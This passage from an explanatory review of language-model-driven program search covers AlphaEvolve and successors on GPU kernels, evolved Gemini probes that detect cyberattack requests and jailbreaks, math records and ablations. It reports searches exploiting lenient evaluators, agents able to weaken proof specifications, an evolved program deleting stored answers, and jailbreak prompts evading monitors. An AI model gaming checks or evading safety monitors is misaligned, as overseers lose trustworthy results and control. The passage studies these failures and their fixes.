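Sakana's project page no longer makes the original claims, including that of a hundredfold gain. It now presents *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which argues that existing benchmarks have loopholes that let incorrect kernels pass and that their test conditions vary too little. The paper introduces robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that tests kernels in more varied situations, and uses language models to look for incorrect kernels before the hardware tests. Sakana reports that these models classify incorrect kernels accurately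 and that the new kernels still beat PyTorch's in practical applications.

### Evolved probes for Gemini

An evaluator can also be misleading even if it has no loopholes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. These probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they take far less compute to run than a second language model that checks every prompt.

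Google DeepMind researchers gave AlphaEvolve a simple existing design, an attention probe, and let it generate and test about 2,500 alternatives in one run. The score weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts 50 times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because almost all users are harmless.

The search closed about half the gap between the starting design and a perfect probe on test data, by the measure used at the time. But the evolved probes improved less on the test data than expected from their scores during the search.

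Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. A probe's training starts from random numbers, and the same design does better from some starting points than from others. A search that keeps the best of 2,500 measurements will therefore favour lucky ones. If every design had a true error of 3%, for example, and luck typically moved the measurement by 0.3 percentage points, the best of 2,500 would appear to have an error of about 2%. To reduce this effect, the team trained each candidate from several starting points. In this example, averaging over four starting points would halve the noise and raise the winner's apparent error to about 2.5%.

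The score also left out some kinds of prompt, including *jailbreaks*, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards. Kramár and colleagues later retrained two of the evolved designs and compared them with other probes on a wider range of data.

| Probe | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Jailbreaks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (starting design) | 87.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
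| Evolved, early in the run | 7.8% | 42.3% | 2.87% |
| Evolved, end of the run | 4.8% | 11.3% | 2.53% |

The evolved probes were far better at finding attacks in very long prompts but worse at catching jailbreaks, which the search had not scored them on. This is consistent with the search's narrow scoring, which covered the long-prompt attacks, but the probes also differ in other ways, including the threshold at which each raises an alarm. Overall, the best evolved probe did about as well as the best ones the researchers designed themselves, though the uncertainties are wide.

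The early program is also much simpler than the final one. The starting design averages over the whole prompt, which dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text. The early program instead takes the strongest signal in each of several channels and adds these up with learned weights. The researchers had come up with nearly the same idea themselves, so they could easily explain why it helped with long prompts. The final program adds gates, a second set of signals and two extra penalties during training. Based on the figures in the table, the early program achieved about two-thirds of the overall gain.

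The score did not penalize complexity, so nothing in it discouraged this growth. Late in the run, the best programs also began to include strange comments about things like "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Kramár and colleagues suspect that one of their own prompts, which asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of, caused this. Such comments are worse than none for a reader who wants to understand the program. The team kept an early program to compare with the final one.

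In a related experiment, the team used AlphaEvolve to try to improve the prompts that tested its defences. Some of the evolved prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator wrongly counted the missing replies as successful attacks. The team changed the evaluator to count a missing reply as a failed attack.

Surprises of this kind were common enough that they now recommend starting with a short run, then checking measurements that the search doesn't optimize. If these lag behind the score, they recommend finding out why and repairing the evaluator before starting a longer run.

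## 2025–2026: open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, an evaluator can often be an exact checker, which rules out some of the faults that misled the searches for better software. Google DeepMind relied heavily on mathematical results when it presented AlphaEvolve in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms*, AlphaEvolve recreated the known solutions for about 75% of more than 50 problems and beat the previous best for roughly 20%. If those groups are separate, it fell short on about 5% of the problems. Davis takes the 75% to include the improvements, which would raise that figure to about 25%.

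The improvements covered 13 problems: seven in elementary geometry, five in analysis and one in combinatorics. Davis points out that on some problems the search may have failed to beat the record because the record is already the best possible.

### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

The most widely noticed result was an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one in the 11-dimensional kissing problem. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed the three-dimensional case in 1694. Newton thought the answer was 12, and Gregory thought a thirteenth sphere might fit. A proof in 1953 showed that Newton was right. Mathematicians know the exact answer only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

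Before AlphaEvolve, the largest known arrangement in 11 dimensions had 592 spheres touching a central sphere of the same size. In their November 2025 paper, Georgiev and colleagues list the record as 593 and the best proven upper limit as 868, so the true maximum could be anywhere in that range.

Davis, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, wasn't sure how much one more sphere matters. The extra sphere closes 0.36% of the gap between 592 and 868, though mathematicians have at times been excited by smaller gains. He was more impressed by two earlier papers on the problem, because he thought their approaches were more likely to lead to further results. Mikhail Ganzhinov found the 592 spheres through a general study of symmetry, in which the 11-dimensional case takes up one paragraph of a 26-page paper. David de Laat and Nando Leijenhorst extended a standard optimisation method and improved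 the known limits in every dimension from 11 to 23.

This criticism of the 593 spheres seems fair, since they come as a list of coordinates with no explanation of why they fit. Davis also asked whether the team had tried other dimensions. According to the later paper, AlphaEvolve matched the record in some lower dimensions and beat it only in dimension 11.

### Sixty-seven problems

Some of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried were already solved, so their known answers show how close the search came.

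| Problem | AlphaEvolve alone | With a hint | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s in which the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d, … never add up to more than 2 or less than −2, for any d | 200 | 380 | 1,160 (proven maximum) |
| Lower bound for the constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality | 1.508 | 1.533 | 1.5675 (exact value) |
| How fast the number of differences in a set of integers can grow relative to the number of sums, as an exponent | 1.21 | – | 1.2715 |

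In the first row, the hint was to try sequences in which the term at position mn is the product of the terms at m and n, at least approximately. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that suggesting a SAT solver would have helped more, but they ran out of time to test this.

AlphaEvolve was suspiciously fast on some other solved problems. For several classical inequalities whose extreme case is a bell curve or a pair of them, it proposed that form almost at once. The team attributes the speed to the language model recognising the formula in the evaluator. An ordinary optimisation program would have produced a table of numbers that looked like a bell curve without identifying it as one. Such recall is useful, but it is little evidence of how the system performs on problems whose answers nobody has written down.

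AlphaEvolve also looked for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, including Sendov's conjecture on the roots of polynomials and Sidorenko's on networks, and found none. Finding none is weak evidence that the conjectures are true, because a counterexample may exist in a form the search would rarely reach.

In one experiment, the team thought it knew exactly which pairs of numbers make a certain inequality about polynomials true, and asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out every other pair. Its polynomials did not rule out all of these pairs. When the team examined them, it realised that it had overlooked the effect of requiring the roots to add up to zero. The corrected analysis led to two new conjectured inequalities, which the mathematician Tang has since proved.

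Some of the new records were soon broken. For a problem that compares sums and differences of two sets, AlphaEvolve raised the bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 integers. Other researchers then reached 1.1731 with methods closer to those behind the original record. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but nobody had taken the time to look for. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. This concedes much of Davis's point, but the next two cases show that the value of a result depends a lot on what kind of object the search produces.

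### A construction for every prime

A *Kakeya set* contains a complete line in every direction. On the three-by-three grid from the cap set problem, where lines wrap around the edges, there are four directions: rows, columns and two kinds of diagonal. The smallest Kakeya sets on this grid have seven points. One example is 00, 01, 02, 10, 11, 20 and 22, which contains the lines 00–01–02, 00–10–20, 00–11–22 and 01–10–22.

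The general problem is to find the smallest Kakeya set when 3 is replaced by any prime p and the plane by a space of d dimensions. The team used generalizer mode because it wanted a rule that works for infinitely many primes; a list of points for p = 13 would be of little interest. The evaluator ran each program on many large primes, scaled the sizes of the resulting sets to make them comparable, and averaged them.

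In three dimensions, one of the evolved programs gives a set of

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Its main ingredient is the list of numbers that are squares modulo p. For p = 5 these are 0, 1 and 4, and the set has 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms and an error of at most some fixed multiple of p, so the improvement is small.

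The evaluator could confirm the size only for the primes it tried, and testing more primes would not have proved a claim about infinitely many. The team therefore passed the program to Deep Think, a Gemini system for long reasoning, which derived the formula and a proof. The team compared the formula with the computed sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, then rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. The result then no longer depended on trusting the evaluator, the language model or the sample of primes.

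This chain could not be completed in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which made it too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the team had to check the proof by hand. The construction turned out to match one from the literature outside a three-dimensional slice, apart from trivial changes of variable. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, though its ideas could have been in the language model's training data.

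AlphaEvolve contributed an idea more clearly on a related problem about *Nikodym sets*, where every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Its first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The team discarded much of this construction, replacing the surfaces by hand with simpler ones and some randomness, and the result was better than any known before. Tao wrote a paper on it.

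AlphaEvolve's first Nikodym sets in the plane, on a q × q grid where q is the square of a prime, left out only about q·log q points. After the team told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without saying how, it eventually found several ways to do so. When the team wanted a general rule, it got better ones by showing the model the best solutions only for small sizes, which presumably made it harder to write a separate trick for each case.

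### A bound without a pattern

Pick two numbers independently from the same distribution on an interval of length ½ and add them. The sum falls in an interval of length 1, and some values are more likely than others. The first *autocorrelation* problem asks how low the peak of the sum's distribution can be. If f is the density of each number, the quantity to minimise is

max over t of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx

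A uniform distribution gives a peak of 2. One explicit formula gives π/2 ≈ 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured was optimal. Numerical searches disproved this by dividing the interval into small steps and adjusting the height of f on each one. The record before AlphaEvolve was 1.50992, and nobody has proved that the peak must exceed 1.28.

In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that adjust the heights. After the team gave it information about a method from the earlier record, it brought the peak down to 1.5032. Damek Davis later tried a range of other optimisation methods and could not improve on the result, so the search had done better than a casual numerical attempt would have.

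The search produced only a long list of heights with no visible pattern. Anyone can verify the bound, but a mathematician can't tell from the heights what the best function looks like or whether the limit is nearer 1.50 or 1.28.

A second autocorrelation problem, which asks how close to flat the distribution of the sum can be, has the same difficulty. The score can't exceed 1, and the old record was 0.889. AlphaEvolve reached 0.896, two other researchers reached 0.902 with a different method, and a longer AlphaEvolve run reached 0.961. Mathematicians have tentatively conjectured that the true limit is below 1. Each record narrows the possible range for the limit but gives no reason to expect it to be below 1.

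Numerical solutions can be useful even without a program if they show a pattern. For the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, a problem about random variables, the team had AlphaEvolve solve hundreds of cases at once. The solutions all looked like bell curves on a grid, which led the team to a proof of how the answer behaves in general. Another paper by Tao covers this proof.

### Lenient evaluators

These successes depended on evaluators that matched the mathematical question, and early evaluators often did not. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the set-up instead of solutions. This usually happened because the question concerned every point in a continuous range, but the evaluator checked only some of them.

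Their first problem, which also involves a function f multiplied by a shifted copy of itself, suffered from this. The aim is to find an f for which the integral of f(x)·f(x + t), divided by the square of the integral of f, stays as large as possible for every shift t from 0 to 1. Mathematicians have proved that the minimum of this ratio over those shifts can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended up with a wildly irregular function whose estimated score exceeded that bound.

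A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that f has height 1 in a very thin spike at each multiple of 0.01 between 0 and 2, and is zero everywhere else. Suppose also that the evaluator estimates the product integral from points 0.01 apart and the area from points 0.001 apart. Every point in the coarser estimate falls on a spike, so the evaluator treats f as 1 throughout the interval, and the product integral comes out as at least 1 for every shift it tests. Only one point in ten of the finer estimate falls on a spike, so the area comes out as 0.2. The ratio is 1/0.2² = 25, about 60 times the proven limit.

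The team fixed this by allowing only step functions with bounded heights and a fixed step width, so that no spike can be thinner than a step. The integral of the product is then also piecewise linear in t, so its highest and lowest values occur at a corner or at an end of the range. A computer can check all of these points, so the score is no longer an estimate. The team didn't return to the first problem, but the same restriction improved the earlier bounds on the other autocorrelation problems.

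Conditions such as "never negative" can fail in the same way. One example is an uncertainty principle for a function and its Fourier transform, which describes how to build the function out of waves. If both are negative at the origin, they can't both become and stay positive too close to it. A function scores well if its last sign change is close to the origin. Each candidate was a polynomial multiplied by a bell curve, which doesn't affect the sign, so the evaluator had to find the polynomial's last sign change.

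An approximate evaluator can overlook a polynomial's brief dip below zero. For example, x² − 2.1x + 1.1024 is negative only between 1.04 and 1.06, so a check at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on would find only positive values. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic and let some errors through with a slower one that used exact fractions. With exact fractions, a program can count a polynomial's roots beyond any given point and so detect even a brief dip. The resulting bounds improved from 0.3521 to 0.3216 as the polynomials became more complicated, though an unpublished human result of 0.3102 is still better.

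A search can also cheat on packing problems. When the task is to fit 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, it can shrink the container a little by letting the pieces overlap. The evaluator therefore added the overlapping area to the score, with a penalty large enough that no locally optimal arrangement could contain an overlap. With this conservative scoring, an invalid arrangement still gets a score that guides the search, but overlaps bring no advantage. AlphaEvolve improved the records for 11 and 12 hexagons. Johann Schellhorn then refined them and noticed that AlphaEvolve had left the final arrangement slightly asymmetric, which a person would probably have corrected.

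Some of the reported records still rest on a lenient test. A *spherical design* is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average as it does over the whole sphere. The evaluator computed an error that is zero exactly when the points form a design, and accepted anything below 10⁻⁸. AlphaEvolve found sets for degrees 19 and 21 that would improve on the published sizes, but a tiny error doesn't prove that an exact design exists nearby. The team had a separate argument that proved an exact solution exists for the 593 spheres, but it left the proof for the designs to future work, so they are strictly only candidates.

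In the *sum-product problem*, AlphaEvolve's score was misleading even though the evaluator counted exactly. The problem is to determine how small the numbers of different sums and different products from a set of N numbers can both be, here in arithmetic modulo a prime p, with N about the square root of p. The standard construction gives about N^1.5. AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better for primes near a billion, but the problem concerns what happens as p grows without limit. With help from Deep Think, the team worked out that the sets resembled an old construction whose advantage depends on log log N, which is about 2.3 for the sets in the experiment and still only 5.4 when N has a hundred digits. The team concluded that the apparent improvement was due to the small sizes. No evaluator that runs on actual numbers could have shown this, because the advantage disappears only at sizes far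 too large to compute.

### Ramsey and Zarankiewicz numbers

Problems about finite networks avoid most of these difficulties because they involve no rounding or sampling. The Ramsey number R(s, t) is the smallest number of people at a party that guarantees either s people who all know each other or t people who are all strangers. For example, R(3, 3) is 6. A single example of a party of 60 people with no 3 mutual acquaintances and no 13 mutual strangers would prove that R(3, 13) is at least 61.

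In 2026, Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bound for R(3, 13) from 60 to 61. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues report in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) that this work improved seven Ramsey bounds. They applied its scoring method to a related problem using OpenEvolve.

The Zarankiewicz number Z(m, n, 3, 3) is the largest number of ones that can be placed in a grid of m rows and n columns without any three rows and three columns having ones in all nine cells where they cross. For a 3 × 3 grid the number is 8, because only the full grid breaks the rule. An 11 × 21 grid has 219,450 combinations of three rows and three columns, and a computer can check them all quickly.

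Each evolved program outputs two grids. The first must obey the rule, and its score is the number of ones, doubled if it equals the best so far and quadrupled if it beats it. The second may break the rule, and adds up to half a point for having few violations compared with a random grid of the same density. An 11 × 21 grid with 116 ones placed at random would contain about 446 forbidden patterns, so one with only 45 would get about 0.45. This rewards programs that are close to finding a denser valid grid, but the reward is always smaller than the gain from adding another 1 to the first grid.

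Bhan and colleagues found grids that match previously proven upper bounds for three sizes, which settles the exact values: 116 for 11 × 21, 121 for 11 × 22 and 132 for 12 × 22. They also give lower bounds for 41 other sizes. Each grid size cost about $15 to $30, and each phase of 100 attempts took about ten minutes.

The three exact values are reliable. The other 41 bounds are harder to judge because Bhan and colleagues know of no earlier explicit bounds for those sizes. When they tested the search on seven sizes with known answers, it found the right value for only four, so a fair number of the 41 bounds can probably be improved, though they suggest that many may already be optimal.

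Of the seven programs that reached optimal values, two do little more than print a finished grid, so they are easy to read but useless for any other size. Two others use grids in which each row is a shifted copy of another. The remaining three remove some 1s at random and put back as many as they can, which might also work for other sizes.

### Evolving the checker

Checking a network can be slow, which limits how many candidates a search can test. A party of 60 people contains about 5 trillion groups of 13, although a good algorithm can rule out most of them without listing them.

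In earlier work on complexity theory, Nagda and his co-authors let AlphaEvolve improve the checking code as well. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the work established new results on how hard it is to approximate problems such as the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities). Such results show that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a certain percentage of the best one.

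Evolving a checker is risky because searches often exploit faulty evaluators. The easiest way to make a checker faster is to skip cases, and a checker that skips the wrong ones will accept invalid structures. The team rechecked the final answers independently, so an error in the evolved checker could waste computing time or wrongly reject a good structure, but it could not put a false result into the published work. Using a fast, fallible evaluator during the search and a trusted one at the end would also suit many other problems where evaluation is slow.

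### Proof as the evaluator

No test is good enough for some programs, even at the end of a search. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) looked for quantum programs that use fewer resources. An ordinary computer can simulate such programs only if they are small or restricted to certain operations, and today's quantum computers are too small to run the large ones. The team, from Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, therefore required a proof in Lean for every result. The search used teams of Gemini 4 agents instead of AlphaEvolve, but the evaluator is relevant to any program search.

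Before a run, researchers write a specification with gaps, and the agents must fill in the program, its cost, and proofs that both are correct. A correctness claim consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. For example, if x is at least 0 and an ordinary program sets y to x + 1, then y will be at least 1. A proof covers every permitted input, whereas the random inputs used to test Google's encryption code could miss a rare failure.

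Agents that can edit files may also cheat at proofs by weakening the statement, changing a definition or adding an assumption. A separate program therefore compares each submission with a frozen copy of the specification and rejects it if the statement, definitions or assumptions have changed. This prevents the kind of tampering seen in the GenProg experiment, where an evolved program deleted the stored answers.

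In most of the tasks, the quantity to minimize was the number of qubits (units of quantum memory) multiplied by the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive operations on error-corrected machines.

| Task | Cost before | Cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the arcsine function | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
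| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

Formal proof contributed least to the largest improvement, which came in the arcsine task. The arcsine program can be built from a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer simulates in seconds, and the agents first searched within that set. This search cut the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 1/260 of the baseline. Proofs then let the agents use other operations, which reduced the cost by a further 11%. Proofs mattered more in the fusion task, because nobody could have tested a program with thousands of qubits.

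In the fusion problem, most of the old program's computation went into the forces between charged particles. The new program handles these forces on a grid of positions instead of momenta. At most two electrons can occupy one point of the grid, so the program no longer has to allow for crowded arrangements that can't occur in nature. This cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step now takes 1.42 times as much computation.

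A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. The fusion specification requires the program to return its spare qubits to zero. If the researchers had forgotten that requirement, Lean would have accepted a program that left those qubits in a useless state. The researchers also chose a cost formula that counts only qubits and T gates, so a program could score well while using far more of the other operations.

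Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) notes that the team did not demonstrate the programs on quantum hardware, and the full simulations would still need more resources than the first error-corrected machines are likely to offer. The savings are Google's own figures, and Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports no mention of an independent evaluation in the company's announcement. However, outsiders can check these figures more easily than Google's data-centre results, because the company has published the specifications, the Lean library and the verified solutions.

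## 2024–2026: how much the evolutionary part contributes

Three things could explain the results of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. One is selection, in which the system keeps high-scoring programs and builds on them. Another is the language model's knowledge of programming and mathematics. The third is the work people do before a run, choosing the problem, writing the skeleton and evaluator, and putting hints in the prompt.

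Researchers can try to separate the effects of selection, the model's knowledge and the set-up by removing one of them. If selection matters most, a model that writes every program from the same starting prompt should do much worse than one that builds on its earlier successes. If the model's knowledge matters most, sampling repeatedly from that one prompt should do well, and a better model should help more than a better search. If the set-up matters most, different search methods should get similar results on the same problem, and changing the set-up should change the results of all of them.

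The first two explanations are linked. Suppose a good program needs four separate improvements, and the model has a 1 in 10 chance of supplying the next one. A search that keeps each improvement needs about 40 attempts. Without selection, the model must make all four in a single program, which takes about 10,000 attempts. If a better model has a 1 in 2 chance, the search needs about 8 attempts with selection and 16 without. Selection should therefore matter less as models improve, at least until users move on to harder problems.

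### Keeping only the best program

In *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested selection without a population. Their loop shows the model the best program so far, asks for another, and keeps the new one only if it scores better. They compared this loop with plain sampling and with three evolutionary systems, FunSearch, Evolution of Heuristics and ReEvo. In ReEvo, the model also writes comments on earlier programs to guide later ones. Each run tested 10,000 programs, with five runs for each model and problem.

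The table gives the best of the five runs with Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model used. The figures are distances from the best known result, so lower is better.

| Method | Admissible set | Bin packing, OR-Library type | Bin packing, Weibull | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 8.89% | 6.88% | 1.44% | 0.088% |
| One-program loop | 4.50% | 5.95% | 0.62% | 0.025% |
| FunSearch | 6.99% | 6.06% | 0.63% | 0.017% |
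| Evolution of Heuristics | 7.69% | 6.57% | 0.68% | 0.0004% |
| ReEvo | 6.29% | 5.95% | 0.60% | 0.006% |

Plain sampling came last on all four problems. On the admissible set, the same 3,003-vector target as in FunSearch's ablations, it fell 267 vectors short, while the one-program loop fell 135 short in its best run. But the loop's average shortfall was 9.39%, only slightly better than plain sampling's 9.79%, and its results varied widely from run to run. ReEvo's average shortfall was 6.93%, and its results varied much less. A population may therefore help mainly by making bad runs less likely.

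Across all the models, selection clearly helped on three of the problems, but Zhang and colleagues saw no significant advantage over plain sampling on OR-Library bin packing. They report that 500 queries in the one-program loop beat 10,000 plain samples with most models and problems. However, their charts plot the top 0.5% of the plain samples, whereas a user would keep only the best one.

Larger models didn't make up for the lack of selection. With plain sampling, GPT-4's results were on average 4.44% from the best known, and those of CodeLlama, an open model with 7 billion parameters, were 4.32% away. An older model with 0.3 billion parameters did much worse, at 9.15%. Some programming ability was necessary, but beyond that the differences were small. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

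### Sampling without selection

Newer models did much better without selection. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with its runs, and the team adjusted some settings in its favour.

The first method is plain sampling. The second works in rounds of 20 programs. After each round, it picks three programs at random from those that ran successfully and adds them to the next prompt with their scores. After ten rounds it starts over. This method doesn't select programs by score, but some selection remains, because programs that crash are dropped and the scores in the prompt show which of the three did best.

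The team tried nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, using Gemini 2.5 models and $20 for each method on each problem. With that budget, ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 rounds and tested one program per round. Here are six of the nine.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
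| Uncertainty principle (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sampling in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and plain sampling did so on four. The team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so chance may explain some of these results. They are still evidence against the idea that elaborate selection is essential. In a separate test on ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. However, small improvements have little time to accumulate over 50 programs, which favours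 the simple methods.

The difference from the 2024 results has at least two plausible causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far stronger than the models Zhang and colleagues used, and the programs do different jobs. In the 2024 tests, the model wrote a short rule that ranked vectors or bins, and the rule could not improve itself while it ran. In the mathematical problems, a program could run for up to five minutes and could be a search program, which does some of the selection itself.

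Feedback still mattered in machine-learning competitions, where first attempts almost never ran without errors. Gideoni and colleagues had to add a step in which the model repairs its own code. Sampling in rounds then beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six of ten competitions, while plain sampling beat it in only two.

### Changing the prompt or the problem

Gideoni and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the search the same. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes the best known result and hints, such as that larger circles may belong in the middle. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a plain description of the task. The simple methods did worse with the hints than without them, possibly because the hints address mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. A comparison in which each system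 has its own prompt may therefore measure the prompts as much as the systems.

The choice of search space had a larger effect. In the uncertainty principle problem, every method got stuck at 0.3521 because the standard formulation builds functions from only a few polynomials. This was just 0.0002 better than the earlier record of 0.3523. When the researchers allowed more polynomials and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20, a gain about 20 times as large. Artificially capping the radius of each circle at 0.1 had the opposite effect, and all three methods stopped at 2.514.

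These results fit the prediction that the set-up determines how far a search can get, at least on problems where every method reaches the limit. They are less informative about the kissing number, where all three methods stopped more than 150 spheres short of the 592 already known.

### Ten circle-packing records for $28

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports an even simpler search that broke ten records listed on Packomania, an online collection of the best known packings. The task is to pack a given number of circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

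The program keeps one solver, as in the one-program loop above. Each iteration calls Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, once with a prompt containing the current solver, its results and the last 12 ideas. The model writes a complete new solver, and a separate exact checker rejects any packing with overlapping circles. The run took about eight hours on a home computer and cost $27.72. The run improved the records for ten circle counts between 101 and 114 by 2.4% to 5.4%, and Packomania accepted the new packings.

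However, the starting solver, a standard optimisation method that tries many random starts, had beaten all ten records before the first paid call to the model. Based on the totals in Sander's log, it accounts for about three-quarters of the final gain over the old records. The later iterations raised the total sum of radii by about 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98. Nearly all of this improvement came from the first five, which cost $4.96. The last nine cost $22.76 and added 0.02.

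The old records were also weak. The record for 101 circles was 5.164, but those for 102, 103, 105 and 106 were all lower. Adding a few tiny circles to the gaps in the 101-circle packing would have beaten all four. The search did no better than the existing records for 26 and 32 circles.

The study shows that one person can run such a search cheaply. The model's suggestions improved the solver, and one that worked, in the fifth iteration, was to give the solver its own islands. But the study doesn't compare the search with plain sampling or with a population, so it provides little evidence of how much either kind of selection contributes.

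### Comparing these tests with AlphaEvolve's ablation

These findings seem to conflict with AlphaEvolve's own ablation, in which the version without evolution did worse on kissing numbers and matrix multiplication. But the tests differ in several ways. AlphaEvolve launched with Gemini 2.0 models, while Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5. They describe AlphaEvolve's budget as unknown but probably much higher than their $20. The ablation also didn't include a one-program loop.

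The closest comparison is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve reached 593 and the simple methods reached 438. But ShinkaEvolve also has a population and reached only 402, so a population alone can't explain the gap. AlphaEvolve had another advantage, because each new search program started from the best arrangement found so far. Sampling in rounds passes on earlier programs and their scores, but not the arrangements.

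Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at much larger budgets. They cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. This supports their view for proofs, but a fair test on problems like the kissing number would give both methods the same model, prompt and budget.

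### What the successors change

Many later systems keep the evolutionary loop and change something else. OpenEvolve copies AlphaEvolve's general design, with islands and a MAP-Elites grid. ShinkaEvolve is designed to use fewer programs, so it rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones and adjusts how often it uses each language model. Its published circle-packing run took about 150 rounds and cost about $12.

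*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model for several distinct programs in one reply. FunSearch took four samples per prompt, but the model wrote each without seeing the others, so they could be nearly identical. Requesting the programs together also saves money because the model reads the prompt only once. If the prompt is 8,000 tokens long and each program is 2,000, five separate calls use 50,000 tokens, while one call for all five uses 18,000.

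TurboEvolve starts by generating five programs per model call. It raises that number by two, up to seven, after three calls in a row bring no improvement to an island's grid, and lowers it by two after three in a row that all bring improvements. Yang and colleagues built it on OpenEvolve and report better and steadier results for the same spending on model calls, across five mathematical tasks and three GPU kernels.

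In *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026), the model writes three functions instead of a complete search program: one creates a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement and one disturbs it. A fixed, human-written procedure called *basin-hopping* combines them. It disturbs the best arrangement so far, improves the result and keeps it if it is at least as good. The disturbances start large, to escape dead ends, and then shrink.

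The team compared ImprovEvolve with GigaEvo, another open system, using the same evolutionary settings and time limits. GigaEvo's complete program fitted 11 hexagons into a larger one with sides of 3.9296, while ImprovEvolve's functions fitted them into one with sides of 3.9245. ImprovEvolve's functions also worked for other numbers of hexagons, but GigaEvo's program produced overlaps when the team tried it on 12. Adding islands brought no benefit in preliminary tests. Here, too, changing the human-written part helped more than changing the population.

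Some records, including those for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons and the second autocorrelation problem, required a person to edit the evolved code first. The autocorrelation record of 0.96258 also used AlphaEvolve's solution as a starting point. Without that help, ImprovEvolve reached 0.9512, below AlphaEvolve's 0.961. Meanwhile, conventional optimisation software had reached 3.9249 for the 11 hexagons without a language model.

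TTT-Discover trains the model during the search. Kravatskiy and colleagues note that it is one of several systems that use reinforcement learning in place of the usual evolutionary loop. The training makes the model more likely to write programs like its successful ones, so it can build on them even when they aren't in the prompt. The 2022 robot experiment had already retrained a model on its successful edits, but between runs.

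#### Agents that run experiments

In most of these systems, the model can't run code before it submits a program. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts each island under the control of an agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run code over a long conversation. Before it submits a program for scoring, the agent can run up to ten experiments of its own, for example on bin-packing streams it has generated.

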